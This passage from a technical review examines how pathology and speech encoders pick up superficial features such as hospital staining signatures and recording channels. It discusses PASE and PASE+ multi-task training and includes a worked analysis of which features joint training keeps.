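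This can happen when the new data contain no examples that would penalise the classifier for using the superficial feature. Suppose every recording for the new task comes from microphone A. Then $s$ is always $+1$, and the term $w_s s$ is a constant that the classifier can offset elsewhere. Training need not bring $w_s$ to zero, whatever its initial value. The dataset looks clean because microphone and label are uncorrelated, but the classifier's output may still be affected when it first receives a recording from microphone B.

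This also helps reconcile the two lines of work. Deep feature reweighting uses data that include the conflicting cases, so a classifier that relies on the microphone loses accuracy during retraining. Removing a correlation from a dataset does not guarantee that the dataset contains enough of these cases. Later experiments with pathology encoders found that fine-tuning on data chosen specifically to penalise a feature can be much more effective.

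### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

A laboratory prepares tissue for a pathologist by slicing it, staining it (usually with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin) and putting it on a slide, which a scanner turns into an image. Laboratories differ in their dyes, procedures and scanners, so slides from each hospital have a recognisable look. Researchers cut the scans into small square patches for the encoder. The tissue is the core feature, and the hospital's look is the superficial one.

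*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) measures how much of this look the encoders carry. The study trained linear probes on ten encoders' representations of 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. The probes identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. Phikon-v2 scored highest on both, with 99.3% for centre and 83.0% for cancer type, so the encoder that looked most useful was also the one from which the centre was easiest to identify.

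The probes must have picked up something about the centres themselves, not just the cancer types. The dataset has equal numbers of patches from 20 combinations of centre and cancer type. A probe that could recognise only the cancer type would have to guess one centre for each type, and would be right 25% of the time. Likewise, recognising only the centre would give at most 25% on cancer type, so the encoders' cancer scores can't have come from the centre alone. However, ten patches came from each slide. If patches from one slide were in both the training and the test data, a probe could partly have been recognising slides, which would inflate accuracy on both centre and cancer type.

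De Jong and colleagues then examined how the centre affected wrong diagnoses. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among the stored patches closest to it. For each error, they checked which centre the neighbours with the wrong label came from. They included only breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres, so 20% of those neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. In effect, the classifier labelled colon tissue as breast tissue because the two images came from the same hospital.

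A nearest-neighbour classifier uses every number in the representation, whereas a linear classifier can learn to ignore some. The researchers therefore tested logistic regression, a linear method, and found that it tended to fail on the same patches. This is weaker evidence, because both classifiers would also fail on a patch that is simply hard to identify.

De Jong and colleagues also doubt that differences between hospitals can be left in the representation and dealt with later without bias. The argument for leaving them in is that self-supervised training is meant to capture differences between images, and differences between hospitals are real. But hospitals treat different patients, so the directions that encode the hospital probably overlap with the ones that encode disease, and removing the hospital directions would damage the disease directions. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes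 a study by Kömen and colleagues that supports this doubt. They tested 20 encoders and corrected both the colours of the images and the representations, but performance still dropped between hospitals.

The strongest evidence that an encoder can be useful without being robust is in Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. They tested 20 encoders on Camelyon, a set of 20,400 patches of lymph-node tissue, with and without breast cancer, from two hospitals. Each combination of hospital and diagnosis had the same number of patches. Nearest-neighbour probes recovered the diagnosis with 93% to 99% accuracy and the hospital with 91% to 100%. Nearly all the encoders carried both features, so the researchers measured which one influenced the distances between patches more.

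For each patch, let $d_{\text{tissue}}$ be the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from the other hospital, and $d_{\text{hospital}}$ the average distance to the five nearest with the other diagnosis from the same hospital. Patches from the same slide don't count. The margin is

$$\frac{d_{\text{hospital}} - d_{\text{tissue}}}{d_{\text{hospital}} + d_{\text{tissue}}}.$$

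The score is positive if the patch is closer to the same type of tissue from other hospitals, and negative if it is closer to different tissue from its own hospital. The four encoders below recognised cancer almost equally well.

| Encoder | Accuracy on diagnosis | Accuracy on hospital | Median margin | Patches with margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
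| CONCHv1.5 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 0.19 | 17.4% |
| Hibou-B | 97.3% | 99.9% | −0.09 | 73.7% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |

A margin of 0.20 means that the different tissue from the same hospital is 1.5 times as far away as the matching tissue from the other hospital. At −0.44, it is less than half as far away. Comparing these encoders by their diagnostic accuracy would not reveal this difference. Even Virchow2, one of the two encoders with the highest median margin, had negative margins for 12.9% of its patches.

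Grisi and colleagues tested whether the margin predicts how much a classifier relies on hospital features. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen representations to recognise the tissue or diagnosis, and gradually increased the correlation between hospital and label in the training data from none to complete. They kept the amount of data and the total numbers for each hospital and each label the same. The test data were balanced, so any loss of accuracy came from what the classifier had learned about hospitals. Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on two other datasets. The correlations were lower, between 0.64 and 0.85, on hospitals absent from training, because the images there were also of a new kind.

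They repeated the experiment with four encoders that represent a whole slide at once, using prostate biopsies from two centres. Averaged over the range of correlations, the classifiers lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy in recognising cancer. MOOZY lost the least although its median margin was slightly negative, so the margin did not exactly predict the order of the losses, though there were only four encoders to compare.

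Carrying a feature is different from relying on it, but the two are related in these encoders. The more accurately a nearest-neighbour probe identified the hospital, the lower an encoder's median margin on Camelyon tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.94. This is partly due to the kind of probe. A nearest-neighbour probe succeeds only if the hospital has a large influence on distances, whereas a linear probe can find it in a direction that hardly affects them. An engineer who uses both probes can therefore learn whether the feature is present and whether it strongly affects distances.

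The ranking also depends on the data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* tested seven models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour and singled out TITAN, a whole-slide encoder, as giving more weight to biology than to staining or scanning. On Grisi and colleagues' prostate biopsies, TITAN had a median margin of −0.30. The two studies used different tissues, hospitals and measures, so their results can both be right, but neither establishes how TITAN would perform on data from another hospital.

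In the tumour study, even the best models lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several other institutions. Adding a few of these slides to the classifier's training data removed much of the loss. This fits the explanation behind last-layer retraining, because the representations evidently contained enough information about the tumours for a better classifier to use. These are losses on test sets and don't measure how many patients would get a wrong diagnosis in practice.

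### Training the encoder against the signature

Two groups have fine-tuned the encoders themselves, rather than correcting each classifier, to reduce the influence of the hospital. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues did this for ten encoders in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). The encoders' average score on PathoROB's robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Among a patch's close neighbours that share either its tissue or its hospital, but not both, the index is the proportion that share its tissue. Average performance on other benchmarks also improved.

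The change in Phikon-v2 was especially large. Before fine-tuning, clusters of its representations of Camelyon patches had an agreement of 0.46 with the hospital and 0.00 with the diagnosis, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.01 and 0.67, although the fine-tuning data included nothing from the five hospitals. The researchers work for a company, Waiv, and have not published their training method, so others can't yet check how general the result is.

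*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a full training method, SPECTRA, which uses the paired images in PLISM. The encoder receives a patch with one combination of scanner and stain, and has to find the same spot of tissue among 900 patches that all share a different combination. Robinson and colleagues' second theorem suggests holding a known superficial feature constant across candidates in this way.

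The robustness index rose by 0.05 to 0.37 for all seven encoders in the experiment. The researchers had also used that index to choose which version of each encoder to keep, so it is not an independent test. Matching the same tissue across scanners and stains is better evidence, because the test included scanners and stains that were absent from training, although the tissue was the same. Accuracy rose from 75–98% to at least 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. Average performance on gene-expression prediction and cancer classification improved for every encoder, but calibration got worse for several.

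Most of the fine-tuned encoders in this experiment reached an index of about 0.9, so about one in ten of the neighbours that the index counts still shares the hospital but not the tissue. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of patches on Camelyon had any neighbours of the kinds the index counts, so it leaves out the rest. Even an index of 1 would show only that tissue outweighs the hospital among close neighbours, and a linear probe might still predict the hospital from the same representation.

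## Training one encoder on several objectives: the PASE speech encoder

The pathology groups fine-tuned their encoders against a known feature. Pascual and colleagues trained the PASE speech encoder on seven self-supervised objectives at once, hoping to make superficial features less likely from the start without identifying any in advance. Their experiments measured how useful the encoder was and how robust it was to noise. They did not test whether it had learned superficial features, and the design of the objectives gives some reason to think it had.

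### From sound to a hundred numbers

PASE takes in raw sound at 16,000 measurements per second. Its first layer has 64 filters, each of which lets through one band of frequencies. An ordinary convolutional layer would learn all 251 numbers in each filter, or about 16,000 in total. PASE uses a design called SincNet, which learns only the lower and upper edge of each band, or 128 numbers in total.

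Seven convolutional blocks follow. Each slides a small set of weights along the signal, and most move in steps of more than one position, which shortens the output. Together they shorten the signal by a factor of 160, leaving one list of 512 numbers for every 10 milliseconds. A last layer reduces each list to 100 numbers. Each list depends on about 150 milliseconds of sound.

The encoder compresses the recording mildly, from 16,000 numbers per second to 10,000, so the representation probably has room for much more than the words and the voice.

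### What the heads predict

Four of the heads predict properties that a standard program can compute from the recording. The other three compare parts of recordings.

| Head | Task |
|---|---|
| Waveform | Reconstruct the sound wave |
| Log power spectrum | Give the strength of the sound at each of 1,025 frequencies |
| MFCC | Give 20 coefficients that summarise the shape of the spectrum, on a frequency scale modelled on hearing |
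| Prosody | Give the pitch, the probability that the voice is sounding, the energy, and how often the wave crosses zero |
| Local info max (LIM) | Decide whether two short slices come from the same sentence |
| Global info max (GIM) | Do the same for averages over one second |
| Sequence predicting coding (SPC) | Decide whether a snippet comes from just after or just before a given moment |

The loss for the first four is the size of the error, squared in every case except the waveform. Speech waves have occasional large peaks, and squaring would give those too much weight. Each comparing head receives an anchor $h_a$, a positive example $h_p$ (such as a slice of the same sentence) and a negative example $h_n$ (such as a slice of another sentence). It outputs a probability $g$ that a pair belongs together, and its loss is

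$$-\log g(h_a, h_p) - \log\big(1 - g(h_a, h_n)\big).$$

Before PASE, Ravanelli and Bengio trained an encoder on LIM alone to recognise speakers (*Learning Speaker Representations with Mutual Information*, 2018). They made the usual assumption that the speaker is what the parts of a sentence have in common.

Pascual and colleagues deliberately kept the heads small. Most have a single hidden layer of 256 units, and only the waveform head is larger, because it has to expand each list back into 160 measurements. A small head can predict the pitch only if the encoder has already put it in an easily readable form, whereas a large head, like a very flexible probe, could compute it from a poor representation. The readable form also helps anyone who later trains a simple classifier on the representation.

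### The averaged gradient

The total loss is the plain average of the seven losses. Before training, Pascual and colleagues rescale the regression targets to a common mean and variance, so that a target with large values does not dominate. Each encoder weight $\theta$ then moves according to the averaged gradient,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial \theta},$$

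and they describe the resulting step as "a compromise among all the worker losses".

A head that has no use for a feature does not keep the encoder from learning it, because that head's gradient is zero. Suppose, as an invented example, that raising one weight makes the representation encode the microphone more clearly. The gradient is −0.7 for LIM, which means that its loss falls as the weight rises, and zero for the other six heads. The average is −0.1, so training still raises the weight. Training would lower it only if encoding the microphone hurt the other heads more than it helped LIM, for instance if the waveform head had a gradient of +0.9.

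PASE trains with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If LIM is the only head that affects a weight, Adam largely cancels the division by seven.

### Results of the first version

Pascual and colleagues trained PASE on roughly ten hours of speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, using about 15 seconds from each of 2,484 readers. They then froze the encoder and trained simple classifiers on three new tasks: identifying 109 speakers, recognising emotions, and recognising speech sounds. To find out whether every head contributed, they retrained the encoder seven times, leaving out a different head each time. The table gives the accuracy with all the heads and the percentage points lost without each one.

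| Head left out | Emotions | Speakers | Speech sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 97.5% | 81.1% |
| Waveform | −3.9 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Log power spectrum | −5.3 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| MFCC | −3.2 | −2.4 | −0.7 |
| Prosody | −5.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| LIM | −1.3 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| GIM | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| SPC | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Removing a head never improved accuracy, and Pascual and colleagues conclude that none is dispensable. But the differences are often small, and they give no margin of error for any of them. They also single out prosody as important for recognizing emotion, reporting that errors increase by 131% without it. Their table implies an increase of 45%, from 11.7% to 17.0%, and removing the log power spectrum raised errors just as much.

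These results support one part of the consensus idea, that an encoder trained on more objectives captures more useful information. They cannot show that the additional objectives removed any information from the representation.

A second experiment compared PASE with the two standard hand-designed inputs for speech recognition, MFCC and filter banks. One of PASE's heads is trained to predict MFCC. Filter banks record the energy in a few dozen frequency bands. The researchers used two classifiers, a simple multilayer perceptron and a recurrent network, which processes the slices in order. They tuned each classifier separately here, so the figures for frozen PASE differ slightly from those above.

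| Input | Speakers, simple | Emotions, simple | Speech sounds, simple | Speakers, recurrent | Emotions, recurrent | Speech sounds, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 96.9% | 90.8% | 81.1% | 72.3% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Filter banks | 98.4% | 94.1% | 80.9% | 75.1% | 92.8% | 85.1% |
| PASE, trained only on the final task | 97.0% | 93.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| PASE, frozen | 97.3% | 91.5% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 92.8% | 84.7% |
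| PASE, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 97.7% | 82.9% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 85.3% |

The frozen encoder beat MFCC in five of the six comparisons but filter banks in only two. With the simple classifier, it trailed filter banks on speakers and emotions. Fine-tuned PASE was the best in every comparison, sometimes by a wide margin, which makes self-supervised training a very good starting point. But fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the bottom row doesn't show what the frozen representation contains.

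The third experiment comes closest to testing for superficial features, because PASE had trained only on clean speech and the new test set, DIRHA, has noise and strong echoes. It consists of 409 sentences that six people read aloud in a home. The recogniser got 34.0% of the words wrong with filter banks, 32.5% with frozen PASE and 29.8% with fine-tuned PASE. An encoder that had learned only quirks of clean audiobooks would have done far worse. But one that had learned the words as well as the quirks might have done just as well, since the recogniser was trained on simulated echoing speech and could learn which parts of the representation to ignore.

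### PASE+ and its distorted inputs

*Multi-Task Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Speech Recognition* (Ravanelli, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduces PASE+, a version of the encoder revised to cope better with noise and echo. PASE+ randomly distorts each training sentence before encoding it. It can add echo (with probability 0.5), background noise (0.4) or a second speaker (0.1). It can also delete a frequency band (0.4), blank out a stretch of time (0.2) or clip the loudest parts (0.2). Each distortion is applied independently of the others, so about one sentence in ten reaches the encoder unchanged.

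The heads still have to predict the properties of the original, clean recording. Added noise that reaches them makes this harder, so training favours an encoder that separates the speech from the noise. Training therefore directly rewards the encoder for discarding some information, which was not the case in the first version of PASE.

PASE+ has twelve heads. Ravanelli and colleagues added two descriptions of the spectrum as targets, 40 filter-bank values and 40 values from Gammatone filters, which imitate the ear. Other new heads predict features computed over windows of 200 milliseconds instead of 25. The regression heads now also predict how their features change over time, and each covers seven neighbouring slices at once. PASE+ keeps LIM and GIM but drops SPC. Its encoder has a new recurrent layer (a QRNN) to capture longer context, and new connections carry the output of early layers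 directly to the end. The representation grew from 100 numbers to 256.

The researchers made these changes one after another, each time measuring the error in recognising speech sounds with the encoder frozen. The noisy test used noises and echoes absent from the training distortions.

| Version | Error, clean | Error, noisy | Change in noisy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASE, 10 hours of training speech | 18.6% | 41.1% | |
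| + 50 hours of training speech | 18.3% | 39.9% | −1.2 |
| + distortions | 18.1% | 37.6% | −2.3 |
| + recurrent layer | 18.1% | 37.0% | −0.6 |
| + direct connections | 18.0% | 36.2% | −0.8 |
| + 256 numbers instead of 100 | 17.8% | 34.8% | −1.4 |
| + new heads | 17.2% | 33.8% | −1.0 |

The distortions account for 2.3 of the 7.3 points gained in noise, the wider representation for 1.4 and the new heads for 1.0. More training speech and the two changes to the network account for the rest. On clean speech, the new heads brought the largest single gain, 0.6 of the 1.4 points gained in total.

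The order of the additions makes the gains hard to compare, because each figure is the gain from one change on top of all those above it. The new heads were added last, when the representation already had 256 numbers, and they might have helped less if it had only 100. The wider representation might also have helped more if all twelve heads had already been in place. Removing one change at a time from the finished PASE+ would show how much each still contributes, as the leave-one-out table did for the first version. The last row also combines several changes, since old heads received new targets and SPC was removed. Each figure is an average of three runs, but the researchers don't report the spread, so a difference of 0.1 may be due to chance.

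Two of the design choices fit poorly with the idea of consensus. Ravanelli and colleagues write that they do not aim to compress the signal, and they widened the representation because it helped. But extra capacity makes it less necessary for the heads to share features. They also note that several of the targets, such as MFCC, filter banks and Gammatone features, are highly correlated, and they think this overlap may act as a further regulariser. However, a near-copy of an existing objective does little to exclude shortcuts, since it usually rewards the same features.

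### A second look at robustness

The PASE+ experiments also test the original encoder, with worse results than the first tests. On noisy speech sounds, original PASE had an error of 41.1%, while plain MFCC had 37.1%. Even when PASE was trained on 50 hours of speech with the distortions, its error was 37.6%. On CHiME-5, a set of recordings of real dinner parties, the recogniser got 72.0% of the words wrong with frozen PASE and 69.5% with MFCC. PASE's 2019 advantage on DIRHA did not carry over to these two other noisy tests. Joint training on seven objectives was evidently not enough to make an encoder robust to noise.

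PASE+ did better than the hand-designed inputs on all three tests. Its error was 33.8% on the noisy speech sounds. On DIRHA it got 28.3% of the words wrong, against 32.0% for three standard inputs combined, but this result calls for some caution because part of the noise used to distort the training data also came from DIRHA. On the dinner-party recordings of CHiME-5, frozen PASE+ got 67.5% of the words wrong. MFCC combined with i-vectors, which describe the speaker and the recording conditions, still did better there, with 65.7%.

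### The missing comparisons

Neither PASE paper tests the claim that consensus reduces the risk of superficial representations. A test would require comparing encoders that differ only in their number of objectives, and measuring the superficial features in each. The smallest set of self-supervised heads in either paper is six, in the leave-one-out runs. The purely supervised version of PASE trained on a single objective, but that was the final task itself, with labels. Neither team trained a probe to test whether the representation encodes the microphone, the room or any other property of the recording.

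Ravanelli and Bengio's encoder trained on a single self-supervised objective, LIM, but it doesn't fill the first gap because it had a different architecture and was tested on different speaker data sets. Its results do show that robustness to echo doesn't require training on several objectives. When the researchers added echo to LibriSpeech recordings, a speaker classifier on the LIM representation had an error of 15.2%, against 17.1% for a network trained directly on the speaker labels. On another data set, the figures were 28.2% and 34.8%. PASE, which trained on seven self-supervised objectives, also beat supervised training in echo on DIRHA.

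Removing LIM lowered speaker identification accuracy by 0.8 points. A rise would have hinted at a problem, because LIM is one of the heads most likely to reward information about the recording. The drop doesn't rule out a problem, because LIM also rewards information about the voice, and information about the recording could itself raise accuracy if a speaker's training and test sentences came from the same session.

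### Why several heads may reward the recording channel

The following is an argument from how the objectives work, and neither team tested it. As a first approximation, the recording channel (the room, the microphone and the compression) makes some frequencies stronger and others weaker by a fixed factor for the whole recording. If $S(t,\omega)$ is the speech at time $t$ and frequency $\omega$, and $C(\omega)$ the effect of the channel, the log power spectrum of the recording $X$ is

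$$\log|X(t,\omega)|^2 = \log|S(t,\omega)|^2 + \log|C(\omega)|^2.$$

The last term does not depend on time, so it adds the same offset to every slice of the recording. The head for the log power spectrum has to predict this offset along with the speech. MFCCs are weighted sums of log band energies, so they contain nearly the same offset in another form. Normalizing the targets with the mean of the whole training set removes the average channel but leaves the differences between recordings. The waveform head has to reproduce the channel's effect too, because that effect is part of the recorded wave it is trained to predict.

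LIM and GIM reward encoding the channel because, like other objectives that match snippets of one recording, they can be satisfied using anything that stays constant within it. The PASE training data has 2,484 readers, so a negative example almost always comes from a different reader. If readers differ in their microphones or rooms, the channel separates positive from negative examples about as well as the voice does. Ravanelli and Bengio write that clean LibriSpeech has no native channel effect. If so, the problem would be much smaller on this data, which a probe could check. Speech from other sources may well have a channel effect.

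Five of the seven heads can therefore use the channel. The prosody head can use some of it, since a more sensitive microphone raises the energy, and hiss makes the wave cross zero more often, though pitch is largely unaffected. Only the SPC head, which PASE+ does not have, gains nothing from the channel. Its positive and negative examples come from the same sentence and share the channel, so knowing the channel does not help to tell the future from the past.

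PASE's several heads should prevent the kind of collapse that the watermarks caused in SimCLR. An encoder that recorded only the channel could satisfy LIM, but it would fail to reconstruct the speech. PASE's representation is more likely to contain both the speech and the channel.

The distortions in PASE+ do not obviously change this. They teach the encoder to remove echoes and noises that the training program added, but the clean targets still contain the original channel. The distortions could even make the problem worse for LIM and GIM. If the anchor and the positive example come from the same distorted copy of a sentence, they also share its artificial echo, which is another clue that they belong together.

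Experiments on speaker recognition support the part of this argument that concerns LIM and GIM. In their review, Lepage and Dehak trained encoders to match two segments of the same recording. With SimCLR, the equal error rate (the error at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) was 23.11% without distortions and 9.05% when each segment was distorted separately. It fell to 3.66% when the researchers used labels to take the two segments from different recordings of the same speaker. They conclude that the usual distortions cannot reproduce the variety of real recording conditions. They also clustered the representations and compared how well the clusters matched speakers with how well they matched recordings. The ratio of the first to the second rose by 8% on average when the pairs came from different recordings.

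Lepage and Dehak (2025), in *SSPS*, had earlier obtained similar pairs without labels. They assumed that an encoder trained in the usual way groups speech first by recording and then by speaker. Once these groups had formed, they took the matching example from a neighbouring group, where it would often be the same speaker in a different recording. With a larger encoder, this cut SimCLR's error from 6.30% to 2.57%, while choosing pairs with speaker labels cut it to 1.72%. DINO, which trains the encoder to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself, improved less, from 3.07% to 2.53%, or to 2.36% with labels.

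Some of these gains may be unrelated to the channel, because a person's voice also changes from day to day, and an encoder trained on pairs from different recordings learns that too. The results show that matching parts of one recording rewards information about the recording. But both studies trained their encoders on a single objective, so they don't show whether PASE's other heads counteract this, although little in the gradients would make them do so.

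### PASE+ against larger encoders

In *SUPERB*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021) compared self-supervised speech encoders on ten tasks, keeping each encoder frozen and training a light classifier on top. PASE+ was the only encoder they classed as multi-task. Its main competitors, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, are both trained to identify hidden parts of a recording. For each hidden part, wav2vec 2.0 learns to distinguish the right content from wrong candidates (a contrastive objective). For HuBERT, a clustering program first sorts all the sounds into groups, and the network learns to predict which group each hidden sound belongs to. The table shows five of the tasks.

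| Encoder | Weights | Training hours | Speech sounds, error | Words, error | Speaker identification, accuracy | Emotion, accuracy | Speaker verification, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter banks | none | none | 82.0% | 23.2% | about 0% | 35.4% | 9.6% |
| PASE+ | 7.8 million | 50 | 58.9% | 25.1% | 38.0% | 57.9% | 11.6% |
| APC | 4.1 million | 360 | 42.0% | 21.3% | 60.4% | 59.3% | 8.6% |
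| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 95.0 million | 960 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 75.2% | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| HuBERT Base | 94.7 million | 960 | 5.4% | 6.4% | 81.4% | 64.9% | 5.1% |

PASE+ did far worse than wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and worse than filter banks at recognising words and verifying speakers. We can learn little about joint training from the comparison with wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, because they had about twelve times as many weights and nineteen times as much training speech. APC is closer in size, at about half as large as PASE+, and trains on one objective, predicting future slices of the sound from past ones. It did better than PASE+ on nine of the ten tasks, all except working out who speaks when in a conversation. But APC had seven times as much training speech as PASE+, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of objectives either.

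In *SUPERB-SG* (2022), a later extension of the benchmark, PASE+ did better than half of the self-supervised encoders at separating the voices of people talking at once, perhaps partly because it was trained with distorted inputs. It did not have this advantage on the other new tasks.

### Speech encoders since PASE

Since then, most leading speech encoders have relied on one main objective, predicting hidden parts of the sound, and have used much larger networks and far more data. The three encoder families that *BabAR* (2026) evaluates on young children's speech are still wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. *Codec2Vec* (2025) applies masked prediction to the discrete units of a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound. *Learning Speech Representations with Variational Predictive Coding* (2026) treats prediction as a general framework connected to many existing objectives. Exceptions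 include Whisper, an encoder trained on very large amounts of loosely labelled speech.

These systems retain parts of PASE. HuBERT forms its first set of groups by clustering MFCCs, the features that PASE's most useful head predicted. WavLM, which extends HuBERT, mixes noise or a second speaker into its training speech (*Spatial HuBERT*, 2023) but takes its targets from the clean version (*Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations*, 2023). PASE+ similarly combined distorted inputs with clean targets.

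Joint training has returned in a smaller form. George, Ameenudeen and colleagues (2026), in *JASPER*, trained one encoder to predict two kinds of group label for hidden stretches of sound. One describes short slices in time, as in HuBERT, and the other describes patches of the spectrum. The loss is

$$\lambda L_{\text{time}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{spectrum}}.$$

They also trained HuBERT on the same 2,000 hours of speech and other sounds as JASPER, for the same number of steps. JASPER scored higher on eight of nine classification tasks, and it identified speakers with 91.2% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for HuBERT. This comparison is much closer to a controlled one than any in the PASE papers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding an objective, because JASPER also hides longer stretches of sound than HuBERT does.

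George and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$, and the best was 0.01, which gives the time objective only 1% of the weight. The encoder had already trained on that objective alone before joint training began, and they report no run that then continued with the spectrum objective alone. The two objectives may therefore have helped mainly because the encoder trained on one after the other, not because both constrained it at the same time. They also did not probe JASPER for the recording channel, which adds a fixed offset to the spectrum patches as it does to the targets in PASE.

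## Which features joint training keeps

As with PASE, the encoder can learn a feature for one head even if another head has no use for it. If the representation has unlimited room, the encoder with the lowest average loss therefore keeps every feature that at least one head can use. Room has to be very scarce before joint training keeps only the features that all the objectives can use.

### Two tasks, each with its own shortcut

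Suppose two laboratories each have a set of recordings labelled angry or calm, and an engineer trains one encoder on both sets, with a separate head for each. The core feature, tension in the voice ($c$), predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in both sets. In the first set, the microphone ($s$) predicts it correctly 95% of the time, because the laboratory recorded most of the angry speech on one device. In the second set, a compression trace ($t$) is also 95% accurate, for a similar reason. Each of these two shortcuts is only as accurate as chance, 50%, in the other laboratory's set. Given the label, the three features' errors are independent.

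The table shows how well the heads can do with different features in the representation. Its last column gives the cross-entropy summed over the two heads. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability a head gives to the right label.

| Features kept | First head's error | Second head's error | Summed error | Summed cross-entropy |
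|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 10% | 10% | 20 points | 0.65 |
| $s$ (or $t$) | 5% (50%) | 50% (5%) | 55 points | 0.89 |
| $c$ and $s$ (or $t$) | 5% (10%) | 10% (5%) | 15 points | 0.44 |
| $s$ and $t$ | 5% | 5% | 10 points | 0.40 |
| $c$, $s$ and $t$ | 5% | 5% | 10 points | 0.24 |

If the representation has room for only one feature, joint training keeps the voice. Training on the first set alone would keep the microphone, which gives an error of 5% instead of the voice's 10%, and training on the second alone would keep the compression trace. This is the strongest case for the consensus claim, because each objective alone leads to a shortcut, while the two together lead to the core feature.

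With room for two features, the encoder keeps both shortcuts and drops the voice. Its heads make fewer mistakes in training than before, but on recordings from a third laboratory, where neither shortcut works, they do no better than chance. Retraining the last layer would not help, because the representation no longer contains information about the voice.

An encoder with room for three features keeps the voice and both shortcuts. Adding the voice to the two shortcuts does not reduce the number of errors, but it lowers the cross-entropy from 0.40 to 0.24 because the heads can be more confident when the voice and the shortcut agree. When they disagree, each head's prediction matches its own shortcut. The first head's score is $2.20\,c + 2.94\,s$, as in the earlier microphone example, so the microphone always outweighs the voice. At the third laboratory, these heads would again be right only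 half the time, but an engineer who retrained the last layer on data without the shortcuts could reach 90% accuracy.

Adding tasks helps protect the core feature but doesn't remove the shortcuts. Suppose there are $K$ tasks, each with its own shortcut, and the encoder has room for $m$ features, where $m$ is at most $K$. Keeping the voice and $m-1$ shortcuts gives a summed error of $10K - 5(m-1)$ points, while keeping $m$ shortcuts without the voice gives $50K - 45m$. The voice is therefore worth keeping whenever $m$ is smaller than $K$. If the heads train on cross-entropy and there are at least three tasks, it is worth keeping even when $m$ equals $K$. But with ten tasks and room for five features, the encoder still keeps four shortcuts alongside the voice. Only an encoder with room for a single feature excludes all the shortcuts, and PASE's representation probably had room for many more.

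Joint training fails to remove a shortcut that the datasets share, even when there is room for only one feature. If both laboratories recorded most of their angry speech on the same device, and the microphone therefore predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in both sets, keeping it gives a summed error of 10 points, compared with 20 for the voice. Adding more tasks with the same flaw does not help, because over $K$ tasks the summed error is $5K$ points for the microphone and $10K$ for the voice. The shortcut also does not have to work equally well in every set. If it is correct 95% of the time in the first set, it has a lower summed error than the voice as long as it is correct more than 85% of the time in the second.

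Real encoders do not have a fixed number of slots for features, although engineers can limit capacity in other ways, as one later experiment did. The example also assumes that training finds the best representation for the available capacity, but it often doesn't.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested which features a network learns when one is easier to compute than another. Each input was a list of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could compute the easy feature from the first 16 digits. The hard feature depended on whether two of the other digits differed, which a linear layer cannot compute. The network's last hidden layer had 64 units, more than enough to represent two yes-or-no features.

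They first trained networks to predict a single label, which the hard feature matched 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the networks relied more on the easy feature. Linear probes could reliably read the hard feature only from networks that were using it. More flexible probes did little better, so the limits of linear probes don't explain the result. A network with spare capacity can therefore fail to learn the more predictive of two features.

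Adding an objective that requires the hard feature can keep a network from neglecting it. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy and the hard feature, so it had to represent the hard one. This is an advantage of joint training, but it does not remove the easy feature.

They then compared this network's representations with those of networks trained on a single label. They measured how differently each network represented every pair of inputs, then correlated these differences between networks. The network trained on both features closely resembled one trained on a label that the easy feature predicted perfectly. The easy feature dominated the comparison even though the network trained on both also represented the hard one.

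They found a similar pattern with another common measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of $U$ be one encoder's representation of an input, and each row of $V$ another encoder's representation of the same input, with the average subtracted from every column. The simplest form of CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(U,V) = \frac{\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U^\top U\rVert_F\,\lVert V^\top V\rVert_F},$$

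where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 0 if the two representations have no linear relationship, and 1 if they are the same apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

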